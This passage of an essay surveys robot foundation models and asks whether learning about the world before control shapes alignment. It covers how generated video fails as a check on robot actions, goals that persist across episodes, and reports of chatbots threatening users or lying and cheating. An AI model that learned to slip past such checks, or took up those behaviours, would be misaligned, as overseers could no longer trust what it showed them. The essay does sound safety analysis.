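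Of these systems, DreamerV3 is the closest to evolution's order, or at least to an infant's, because it has a reward from the start of training and learns about the world in pursuit of it. Wheaton argues that the dangerous sequence is to acquire a goal first and then an understanding of what the trainers want. DreamerV3 has the goal, but nothing in Minecraft could teach it about its trainers. An agent that learned in the same way among people, and became much more capable, might also learn what its trainers want.

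Two details make even that agent less like evolution's products. Gradient descent adjusts the actor's weights directly, whereas selection could reach people's values only through the genome. And the actor's objective looks far ahead only within an episode. It discounts later rewards so slowly (with $\gamma = 0.997$) that one 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its value, but the calculation stops when the episode ends. Wheaton's scenario needs goals that reach past the current episode, and nothing in this objective asks for them. (Training could still produce them by accident, of course.)

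### GEN learns from hands

The robotics company Generalist drops the separate prediction stage without replacing it with a reward. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes the company's first large model, which trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. The company measured the model's progress by how well it predicted the next action.

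GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on more than half a million hours of data. According to Generalist, this data came from inexpensive recording devices that people wore while they worked, and none of it came from robots. Adapting the model to a particular robot and job then took about one hour of robot data, and Generalist also used reinforcement learning to improve the results.

In a separate essay, Generalist says it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. The other 1% presumably comes from an existing network. Generalist calls both vision-language training and video a "crutch" for builders who are short of robot data. Its founders helped invent VLAs, so this is at least an informed opinion.

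It also goes straight to the weakness in the evidence from VLAs and WAMs, whose builders put knowledge first largely because robot data were scarce. Generalist no longer considers its data scarce. With GEN-0 it reported that error on a new task fell predictably as the pretraining set grew, following

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded action sequences, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to each task. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If other companies can collect data on this scale, the practical reason for borrowing a vision-language model may disappear, and the knowledge-first order could go with it.

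But GEN breaks only half of that order. It learns about the world and how to act in it at the same time, so it has no purely predictive stage, though the reward still comes last. Until then, the model only predicts what a person's hands did next, much as a language model predicts what a person wrote next. GEN's training order is very different from evolution's, and its training is arguably closer to a language model's than π0's is, since π0's action network has only been trained on control.

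What GEN learns at this stage goes beyond the tasks its users teach it. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports on a model that had been pretraining for over eight months. The model was tested on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of each, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. It succeeded in 59% of trials on average. In other tests, developers tuned models only to put one block into one bowl, but some of these models also sorted blocks by colour. One lifted away a sheet of paper covering the bowl and sometimes put it back afterwards.

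A robot that puts the paper back without being asked might also clear away tea that someone still wants. Generalist acknowledged this kind of problem in its GEN-1 announcement, writing that success depends on the user, that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do, and that improvisation can therefore be a liability.

### Cosmos 3 and LingBot-VA 2.0 mostly keep the order

NVIDIA sums up the training data for its Cosmos 3 models in one list: 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. This makes it look as though actions were in the mixture from the start. The technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), gives a different order:

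1. NVIDIA takes a vision-language model and trains it further on text about images and videos, then on questions about robotics, driving and similar subjects. The two larger Cosmos models start from the open Qwen3-VL, and the smallest starts from NVIDIA's own networks.
2. It copies the resulting weights into a second network, the generator, which learns to produce images, video and sound while the original network stays fixed.
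3. It adds actions in a stage called mid-training, where they make up a quarter of the mixture.
4. It tunes the model for a particular use, such as controlling one type of robot arm.

For the 16-billion-parameter version, the second stage used about 31 trillion tokens and the third used 2.4 trillion. The generator had therefore processed roughly 93% of the tokens in those two stages before it was trained on any actions. Much of the third stage was still prediction, because the model learned to predict video from actions and infer actions from video, as well as generate both together. Two-thirds of the 61,300 hours of action data showed people's hands at work, and less than 9% came from robots.

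Cosmos 3 learned from text, images and video before it learned from actions, so it is one of the fuller examples of learning about the world first, not a counterexample.

The action stage seems to help. NVIDIA trained two policies for the same robot arm with the same recipe, data and computing budget. The policy that started from a checkpoint already trained on the varied action data succeeded in 36.8% of RoboLab's simulated trials, compared with 28.1% for the one that started from a base checkpoint. The action data are the more natural explanation for this gap because the two policies differed in their earlier training, although NVIDIA credits the architecture.

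The order is less clear in LingBot-VA 2.0, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained at Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, they argue that a generator built to make film clips is a poor starting point for a robot. Such a generator processes all the frames of a clip together, while a robot can't see the future, and retraining the generator on scarce robot data may damage what it learned from the web.

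They built a new video-and-action network instead. A smaller network first learned to compress video and to infer a latent action between neighbouring frames, so that ordinary web video could supply something like actions. The main network then trained on five tasks at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \sum_i \pi_i(\tau)\, \mathcal{L}_i$$

$\tau$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and $\pi_i(\tau)$ is the share of training that goes to task $i$. Early on, most training went to generating images from captions. The emphasis then moved to generating video, and finally to predicting video and actions together, including from recordings of people. Every task kept some share because Zhang and colleagues feared that strictly separate stages would make the model forget earlier tasks.

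LingBot-VA 2.0 learns some control from the beginning but most of it late. Although it is described as trained "from scratch", a frozen, pretrained language model processes its instructions, and a frozen vision model guided the compression network. It has moved from learning about the world and then control in strict sequence to shifting gradually between them, and reward never comes first.

### The case for learning from experience

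Today's exceptions are either too limited to matter much or less exceptional than they look. A bigger challenge to learning about the world first is an argument about what more capable systems will need. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

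Silver and Sutton argue that AI developers will soon have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that imitation can't discover what no person knows. An agent that had learned to reason from people a thousand years ago might have explained physical events by the will of a god. To do better, it would have had to make predictions, test them and change its mind. Human ratings impose a similar limit, because raters who judge an action in advance can mark down a good strategy they don't understand. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action led to. An agent that teaches a language could be rewarded for its pupil's exam results.

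The argument applies directly to robots, because a robot trained only to imitate its operators is not trained to work faster than they do. GEN-1, which also learned from experience, can work faster than its demonstrations. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, while its predecessor and π0 each take about 34.

But the essay is mostly about how much agents learn from experience compared with human data, rather than which comes first. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated a thousand times as many, 100 million, by trial and error. Silver and Sutton likewise expect the new agents to build on today's technology. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, did learn without human games, but it had exact rules to practise with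 and a clear result for each game. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of that kind never progressed to messier problems with less definite rewards.

Robots have a further reason not to start from nothing, which is that practice is slow and breaks things. Generalist compared success rates on three jobs, each of which GEN-1 learned with about an hour of robot data:

| Job | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
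|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also has better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, so the first two columns better isolate the effect of pretraining, which raised average success from 19% to 64%. The company ran these tests itself, but they suggest that a robot learns much more from its own experience after it has learned from people's. They don't show that prediction has to come before action, because the pretraining consisted of action data.

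Silver and Sutton note that physical trials take time, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. Simulators can avoid the delay. Hand-built ones are good enough for walking, which depends mainly on joints and floors, but nobody has written out the physics and habits of a household. A learned simulator might cover more of them, but it would have to be trained on the world first, so learning about the world would still come first, in another part of the system.

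Silver and Sutton also accept that agents which act alone for long periods will give people fewer chances to step in, and that ways of thinking that are less human may be harder to interpret. As a safeguard, they propose a reward that changes, though they don't claim that it guarantees alignment. A network would combine measured signals according to what the user asked for, and the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time. If the kitchen robot's owner complained about the missing tea, the reward would then account for unfinished drinks.

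An agent that starts from a pretrained model and then learns mostly from reward wouldn't repeat evolution's order, because it could have the concepts its trainers care about from the beginning. But if its ratio of reward-based experience to pretraining data matched AlphaProof's, those concepts would have to last through a thousand times as much experience as the data they came from.

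## Does the early knowledge survive control training and guide action?

Control training can undo the benefit of pretraining in two ways. It can overwrite what the network knew, so that a model that once recognised a half-full mug no longer represents the tea. Or the knowledge can survive without guiding action, so that the model still represents the tea but the arm takes the mug to the sink anyway. The robot's behaviour looks the same in both cases, but preserving more of the original network would only help with overwriting.

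### How a new action network damages its backbone

π0's action network, which starts with random weights, reads from the backbone through attention, an operation that lets one part of a network look things up in another. During training, gradient descent traces every error in the predicted movement back through this connection and adjusts the backbone as well. Early on, the errors mostly reflect the action network's arbitrary weights, so the adjustments are close to noise as far as the backbone is concerned. They still alter the weights that hold its knowledge of words and pictures.

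*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) describes a failure in which a π0 robot, asked to put a spoon in a bin, grasped a piece of rubbish instead. The researchers work at Physical Intelligence, so they were criticising their own company's model.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, gives the backbone a separate way to learn about control. It learns to predict actions as tokens, using the same next-token loss as for text, and its training data also include captions and questions about images. The action network learns by flow matching at the same time, but its errors stop before they reach the backbone. Within each attention layer, the action network receives

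$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the information available from the backbone and from the action network itself, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights that attention gives them. The stop-gradient operation, sg, leaves its input unchanged but makes gradient descent treat it as a constant. (The backbone's part in computing $P_{ab}$ gets the same treatment.) The action network can therefore read from the backbone but can't alter it.

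In one test, a robot had to put household items in a drawer in places it had not seen in training. The insulated model succeeded most often and followed instructions best, while letting the gradients through harmed instruction following. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform about as well. The results on DROID were less clear. The insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49, and π0-FAST, a version that outputs compressed action tokens, scored 0.45, each with a margin of ±0.09.

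Training on captions and image questions seemed to provide some of the same benefit as blocking gradients. A model trained on them could follow instructions well even when gradients weren't blocked, and this data was particularly important for objects that the robot data didn't include.

These experiments, though, measure what the robots did, which is only indirect evidence of what they knew. Driess and colleagues hypothesise that a policy that keeps more of its pretraining will pay more attention to instructions, and they treat better instruction following as a sign of less damage. They also concede that their model sometimes fails to follow instructions, probably because of correlations in its training data.

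### What the policies forget

A more direct test is to ask a trained policy questions in words. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0-FAST and π0.5, which both started from PaliGemma. It asked the policies about ordinary photographs and the state of objects in robot scenes, and measured success on LIBERO's simulated tasks.

| Model | Photographs | State of objects | LIBERO-Object tasks |
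|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 44.4% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 15.5% | 88.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 96.0% |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma | 48.7% | 32.3% | 93.3% |

π0.5 did worst on both sets of questions, although its training had included web data. When asked to describe a scene, it produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan".

π0-FAST has no separate action network, so no randomly initialised action network can have sent noise into its backbone. It still lost most of its ability to answer questions. Insulation therefore removes only one cause of forgetting, and training on robot data can apparently do plenty of damage without it. Yet Driess and colleagues found that π0-FAST follows instructions well. It seems that a policy can become nearly useless at describing a table and remain fairly good at picking up what someone names.

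Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, report an even steeper fall. After they trained Qwen3-VL on robot data, its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, dropped from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the network had presumably stopped giving yes-or-no answers, and the score can't show whether it still recognized the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-answering data didn't prevent the decline. This seems to conflict with the benefits that Driess and colleagues found from such data, though they measured those benefits by robot behavior.

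Some kinds of knowledge survive control training better than others. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it came from and finds substantial losses in nearly every category, the largest in areas such as traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. Knowledge of colour survived. The paper's hypothesis is that models lose knowledge that robot data don't contain, but keep knowledge of colour because it helps a robot find the right object. That is discouraging for the tea example, since a robot can reproduce most recordings without recognising whether somebody has finished a drink.

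*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is about policies that learn one task after another. Its title sounds more encouraging, but a policy could keep its old robot skills and still lose its general knowledge.

Forgetting on this scale doesn't seem to be the price of learning to act. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the policy's, split the difference in each layer into separate directions of change, and learned how much of each to keep:

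$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of a change, $u_k v_k^\top$ is its direction, and $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the change that is kept. The merged π0.5 regained most of the lost performance on photographs and stayed within three points of the original policy on all three sets of robot tasks. One set of weights can evidently handle both photographs and robot control, but the recovered knowledge came from PaliGemma's own weights, so this doesn't show that the policy had retained it.

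### Freezing the backbone or changing all of it

The obvious way to protect the early knowledge is to freeze the pretrained backbone and train only the new parts. When Driess and colleagues tried this, performance fell to 0%. They attribute the failure to their backbone, PaliGemma, never having been trained on robot data. Freezing did work for Orca, whose backbone had extra training on how scenes change, so success probably depends on how much of what a robot needs the backbone has already learned.

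TwinBrainVLA uses two copies of the same vision-language model. One copy stays frozen, while the other learns to control the robot and can draw on the frozen copy's activations. On four simulated tasks, adding the frozen copy to a 4-billion-parameter model raised the average success rate from 55.2% to about 65%. A single trainable model with 8 billion parameters reached only 56.3%, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. This is fairly good evidence that general knowledge helps a robot act when the robot still has access to it, although Yu and colleagues tested their own system.

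Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a lighter method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. *Actions as Language* (2025) combines LoRA with robot actions written as ordinary text. The resulting policy kept over 85% of the base model's performance at answering questions about images, and its evaluation included more than 800 experiments on real robots.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero by updating every transformer block in the video network, freezing only the text encoder, the image encoder and the video compressor. They report in a footnote that LoRA "led to suboptimal results", but give no figures.

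The two models may have had different amounts to learn. Writing actions as text keeps the robot data close to what a language model already handles, whereas DreamZero had to learn a new kind of output. DreamZero also keeps predicting video, its original task, throughout control training. This might protect some of its knowledge, but robot footage is much narrower than web video.

### The right word and the wrong object

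Knowledge that survives control training may still have little effect on what the robot does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by keeping the scene the same and changing only the object named in the instruction. For example, a policy that had learned to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene might then be told to pick up the barbecue sauce. The alternative objects were always visible and within reach, and in simulation they all appeared in the training data.

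The simulated tests used ten scenes and the real ones used six, with six objects in each scene. The table shows which object the robot approached or tried to handle.

| Setting | Policy | Object now requested | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 (VLA) | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM (WAM) | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA (WAM) | 1.8% | 96.3% |
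| Real robot | π0.5 (VLA) | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots completed the wrong task in 69.5% to 95.0% of trials. With the ordinary instructions, all four policies succeed on more than 98% of these simulated tasks, so a standard benchmark would have shown little sign of a problem.

The policies do use language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success on the same simulated tasks fell to between 49.2% and 87.0%. On LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share the same scene, it fell to 12% or less. The policies appear to rely on the instruction mainly when they can't infer the task from the scene.

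Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, on the two VLAs to identify which object the current instruction named. The probes were almost always right, both before and after fine-tuning. This test is easy to pass, because the probes used the activations for the instruction's own words, which should carry some trace of a name like "barbecue sauce". But the result rules out the simplest explanation, that the name gets lost.

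Other measurements suggest that the object's name has little influence later in the model. By one attention-based measure, the instruction supplied 9.7% of the input to π0.5's action network on the real robot, and 13.5% for GR00T. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations for different instructions clustered by the object named, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. In one example, attention from the words for barbecue sauce stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes a cause.

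The most likely cause is the training data. If a scene always comes with the same task, "pick up what the instruction names" and "pick up the tomato sauce when the table looks like this" produce the same actions in every recording, so the imitation loss doesn't favour following the instruction. Wheaton doubted that such a perfect proxy could last through diverse training. The proxy lasted here, but the training didn't vary the task within each scene.

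The VLAs in DreamZero's tests grasped objects indiscriminately, which looks like a similar problem. DreamZero's developers attribute this to overfitting on pick-and-place data, but don't report how often it happened. They say DreamZero behaved differently, but it wasn't included in the later experiment. Predicting video doesn't always prevent the problem, since both WAMs that Jiang and colleagues tested went for the requested object less than 2% of the time.

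If the mug went to the sink in every recording of a particular kitchen, a household robot with this fault might take it there even after its owner had said to leave the tea alone.

### Does the predicted video steer the robot?

WAMs that generate video seem to offer a safeguard. Someone could watch the predicted clip before the robot moves, and stop the robot if the clip shows the mug going to the sink. This works as a check on what the robot will do only if the clip and the actions are closely connected.

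Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then faithfully carried out. Their 5-billion-parameter version was more prone to visual hallucinations, which led to mistaken movements. These failures suggest that the predicted video is close to a plan, and that a better video model would directly make a better robot.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) question whether a robot needs a generated video clip at all. Their policy, built on the video model Wan2.2, learns to predict video during training but generates none when running. The action network uses features of the current frame and has no access to future frames, even during training. They compared this design with three variants on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-arm tasks.

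| Version | Learns to predict video in robot training | Generates video when running | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Joint variant | Yes | Yes, along with the actions | 90.6% |
| Video-first variant | Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% |

Training the model to predict future video added eight points, but generating that video brought no benefit. The version without video training apparently still started from Wan2.2's pretrained weights, so the eight points measure the effect of continuing to predict video on robot data, not the effect of the original pretraining.

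Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, found a similar benefit in a VLA. They kept the number of training samples fixed but used half of them to teach the policy to predict features of future images. On LIBERO, average success rose from 96.5% with action training alone to 98.15% with the best choice of features, and the policy received no predicted future when it ran. But policies that used three-quarters of their samples for prediction did worse on LIBERO than matching versions trained only on actions.

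These results don't contradict DreamZero's. Ye and colleagues describe where one network's errors appear, and Yuan and colleagues show that a related design can act just as well without producing a clip. Both findings would make sense if video training is useful because it builds an internal representation, from which a network such as DreamZero generates the clip and the actions together. The clip and the actions would then usually agree, even if the clip didn't cause the actions.

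This makes a predicted video useful but less trustworthy as a check on what the robot is about to do. If the robot had to work out its movements from the clip, a clip showing the mug undamaged would be strong evidence that the robot was about to avoid damaging it. If the clip and the movements both come from a shared representation, the clip is reliable evidence only to the extent that the two have matched in the past, and they could stop matching in an unfamiliar kitchen.

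Developers may also drop the clip for speed. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds to produce its actions, which Yuan and colleagues say is more than four times faster than existing WAMs that predict the future first. Fast-WAM's video network could still generate a clip for inspection, but the action network would not have used it.

### When the video and the movement disagree

The video a WAM generates sometimes doesn't match the robot's actual movement. *Making Foresight Actionable* (Qiu, Li et al., 2026) tested a humanoid controlled by a WAM built on Cosmos-Predict2.5. Given one image of an apple and a banana, the WAM could generate a sensible clip of the arm moving towards whichever fruit was the target, but the real hand often missed it.

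Researchers replaced the video network's activations at one location at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed. In one example, the most influential location was on a person in the background. They argue that video training shapes the activations to reproduce pictures, including details such as the pattern on a tablecloth, whereas grasping a banana depends mostly on the small area where the hand meets the fruit.

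Qiu and colleagues' fix, AGRA, adds a loss that pulls the video network's activations towards those of DINOv2, an image encoder whose features separate objects and surfaces more cleanly. Success on familiar tasks rose from 34% to 80%. They tested only two kinds of task and say AGRA doesn't fully solve the mismatch.

Their WAM's design makes the mismatch less surprising. Its action network uses activations from a single pass of the video network at the highest noise level, long before the video is finished. DreamZero, by contrast, denoises the video and actions together, which may be why its movements match its videos more closely.

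*EVO-WAM* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a WAM had to put a stapler on a weighing scale. In the generated video, the stapler moved onto the scale. When the accompanying actions were replayed in a simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale but left the stapler on the table. The attempt passed a check of the video alone but failed one that used a separate inverse dynamics model to test whether the video and actions matched.

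In these examples, the clip showed the requested task, but the robot was too clumsy to do it. That is less troubling than a clip in which the mug stays put while the arm reaches for it. Someone who watched only the clip would miss both mismatches.

Developers can train a model so that its video predictions and actions agree more closely. *CtrlWAM* (2026) trains on deliberately altered actions paired with simulations of their consequences, so the model also learns what bad actions lead to. It reports better consistency between video and actions in driving, but it leaves to later work any tests where the model's actions affect what it observes next.

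A single clip also shows only one possible outcome. *PAWBench* (2026) tests whether video generators produce different outcomes with the right probabilities, and finds that current ones miss some possible outcomes altogether, even when each clip looks plausible. A clip in which the tea stays in the mug is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a spill, and generating more clips may not help if the model rarely produces spills.

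A better check could take the actions from an inverse dynamics model that doesn't receive the instruction, as in the restricted version tested for OpenWAM. This would leave fewer ways for the actions to bypass the video. A separate model could then compare the actions with the video, as in EVO-WAM. Even so, DreamZero predicts only 1.6 seconds ahead, so its clip might show the gripper closing on the mug's handle but not whether the mug is going to the sink or just out of the way of a plate.

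### How fine-tuned language models differ

A language model fine-tuned into an assistant can still answer questions about photosynthesis or traffic signs. Fine-tuning changes what it knows and how it responds, but rarely causes a collapse like the one in the robot policies' test scores. One reason is probably that an assistant's training examples are still text. The 85% retention in *Actions as Language* supports this, since that policy's actions were also written as text. However, the policy also used LoRA, which may explain some of the retention.

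Chatbot and robot developers also have different commercial incentives. A chatbot has to answer questions to sell, so its developers test whether training has damaged that ability and correct it if so. A company that sells a laundry-folding robot has little reason to check whether the robot can still describe a room.

An assistant can also know something without acting on it, as in the slogan about the genie that knows but doesn't care. But an assistant answers and acts largely through the same text output, and pretraining has already connected its knowledge to that output. In a robot, control training has to connect knowledge to movement, often with far less data. Carlsmith was encouraged that fairly basic RLHF produces decent behaviour in new situations, whereas the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested usually failed to switch to a different object on the same table.

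This comparison is a little unfair to robots, because assistants train on a far wider variety of requests than the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object. The gap may be due more to the variety of training than to having a body. Jiang and colleagues call for training in which several actions are reasonable in the same scene and the robot needs the instruction to choose between them. For the kitchen robot, that could mean recording the same breakfast table twice, once with an instruction to clear everything and once with an instruction to leave the tea.

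## Does watching people teach a model to act like them?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that this link between a language model's pretraining and its output explains much of why language models seem fairly nice, and why the systems he expects to replace them won't be.

### From reading to writing

When the next letter in a training text is "a", gradient descent makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. An observation of what somebody wrote therefore becomes a tendency to write it. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks people forget how strange it is.

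Byrnes argues that a brain can't directly turn its predictions about what it observes into actions. When a person watches someone lift a teapot, their brain predicts the next sights and sounds. To lift a teapot themselves, they have to send commands to their own arm, and there is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands. People do copy each other, but Byrnes argues that, unlike pretrained language models, they do it because they want to, and their wants go back to reward signals. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

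Byrnes illustrates how much of a model's competence comes from imitation with admittedly made-up probabilities of producing a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights might succeed with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, RLHF to 1%, and reinforcement learning with an automatic checker to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. On this view, later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others.

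He explains good conduct in the same way. The internet contains plenty of kindness, and people who write kindly are rarely planning to betray the reader. A model that copies them learns both the kindness and the human-like desires and habits behind it. RLHF then removes much of the grumpy and incoherent output. Raters can't tell sincere niceness from niceness that would end at the first good opportunity, so RLHF can't separate the two, but pretraining has produced far more of the sincere kind.

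A system that learns only from reward has no such head start. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns what Ahmed wants and what queueing leads to, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Byrnes expects future AI to learn about people in this detached way. He means a brain-like system that combines a world model with an actor and a critic, as DreamerV3 does, and he says nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about kindness.

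That forecast is much more speculative than his account of pretraining, and his claim that competent human behaviour comes entirely from reinforcement learning is also contestable. He concedes that imitation can generalise badly, citing the death threats from Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, and that training for competence seems to make recent models lie and cheat more. Still, he is right that next-token training turns observed text directly into output, although video complicates this.

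### One clip, three translations

A video model trained on clips of people pouring tea learns to generate clips of people pouring tea. That is enough for a company that sells film clips, but a robot also needs something to turn the frames into motor commands.

A video clip might show a hand lifting a teapot, tilting it slowly over a mug, and stopping when the tea is two centimetres below the rim.

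An inverse dynamics model could infer the commands from the frames, but it learns from robot recordings, so it may be of little use on footage of a human hand. DreamZero avoids this problem by predicting both a clip of the robot's own gripper pouring the tea and the matching movements. Builders can also track the person's hand in three dimensions and treat the palm as a gripper. With either method, the robot stops pouring before the tea reaches the rim because people do.

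Latent-action pretraining (LAPA) replaces the commands missing from video with codes inferred from the changes between frames. A vision-language model learns to predict these codes from an image and an instruction, so it learns that "pour the tea" goes with lifting, then tilting, then holding still. Fine-tuning with a new output layer on a small set of robot demonstrations then teaches the model to output real commands, though the sequence of movements still comes largely from the person in the video.

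A planner such as V-JEPA 2 could instead use the clip to improve its predictions of where tea goes. The robot moves only once it has a goal, such as a picture of the full mug, and the planner then searches for actions that lead to that goal. The robot may pour from the other side, or much faster than the person did. The person may have poured slowly to avoid splashing a guest, but the goal doesn't favor pouring slowly unless a splash would make the result look less like the picture.

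### Seventy thousand hours of Minecraft

OpenAI came close to reproducing language-model pretraining with video. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to learn Minecraft from the videos that players post online. These videos show the game but not which keys the players pressed.

Contractors supplied the missing data by playing the game while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes in 128 frames (6.4 seconds) at a time and infers the action at each frame. The model can use the frames after an action as well as those before it, so it doesn't have to work out what the player was planning. If the inventory screen has just opened, for example, the player must have pressed the inventory key. On recordings held back from training, the model identified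 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

The team then collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web. They kept roughly 70,000 hours that showed the ordinary survival game without channel logos or other clutter, and the inverse dynamics model labelled all of it. A second network, with half a billion parameters, learned to imitate the players by minimising

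$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is a frame, $a_t$ is the inferred action, and $p_{\text{IDM}}$ is the inverse dynamics model. The policy receives only the frames up to the present, while the inverse dynamics model that produces the labels also receives later frames. Otherwise, this is the next-token loss with keypresses in place of words.

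Relatively little labelled play was needed. In a smaller experiment, the benefit levelled off at around 100 hours, which would cost about $2,000. Labelling 70,000 hours by hand would have cost millions.

Without any reward, the policy learned to chop down trees, turn logs into planks, swim, hunt animals, and take items from chests in villages. It still played poorly, averaging 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Training it further to imitate contractors building simple houses greatly improved its crafting, and it began making stone tools.

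Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning. They gave the agent ten minutes in a new world and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Pretrained policy | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted an iron ingot |
| Pretrained policy, then imitation of early-game videos | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
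| The same, with no penalty for drifting from the earlier policy | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The agent with random weights failed because it almost never did anything that earned a reward. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and an agent that randomly attacks half the time has a one in $2^{60}$ chance of doing that. Imitation made such sequences common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them.

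The penalty in the last row works much like the one in Dreamer 4's training:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{pt}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is the frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes. The agent had watched players smelt iron, for example, but smelting earns nothing until the agent has mined some iron, and by then training on the early rewards may have erased the skill. (The run without the penalty also used a lower learning rate, because the usual one worked even worse.)

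Baker and colleagues designed the penalty to fade. Its weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended near 0.027. They wanted to protect the copied skills early on but eventually let the agent maximise reward, even if that made it play unlike a human. If the agent had also picked up a considerate habit that earned no reward, the penalty's protection of that habit would have faded at the same rate.

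VPT shows that a model can learn to act from video on a large scale without a reward. Baker and colleagues draw much the same distinction as Byrnes: ordinary video modelling provides only useful representations, while their method learns to act during pretraining. But Minecraft removes the hardest part of the problem, since the agent has the same mouse, keyboard and view as the players, whereas a robot's hands differ from those of the people it watches.

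### When the body changes

LAPA was an early attempt to deal with that difference. *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with VPT's method on a simulated robot that pushes blocks. When the video and the labelled data came from the same simulator, LAPA succeeded 62% of the time on familiar tasks and VPT's method 44%. When the video showed real robots instead, LAPA succeeded 33.6% of the time and VPT's method 18.0%, barely better than the 15.6% for a model with no such pretraining. The inverse dynamics model in VPT's method seems to label video badly when the video comes from a different setting than its training data.

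A model pretrained only on 220,000 short clips of people handling everyday objects, then fine-tuned on 150 robot demonstrations for each of three real tasks, scored 34.0% on average. The same network scored 21.2% without the human clips, and OpenVLA, which was pretrained on recordings of a different robot arm, scored 30.8%. With 54 trials per model, the small lead over OpenVLA is weak evidence, but the gain over no pretraining is more believable.

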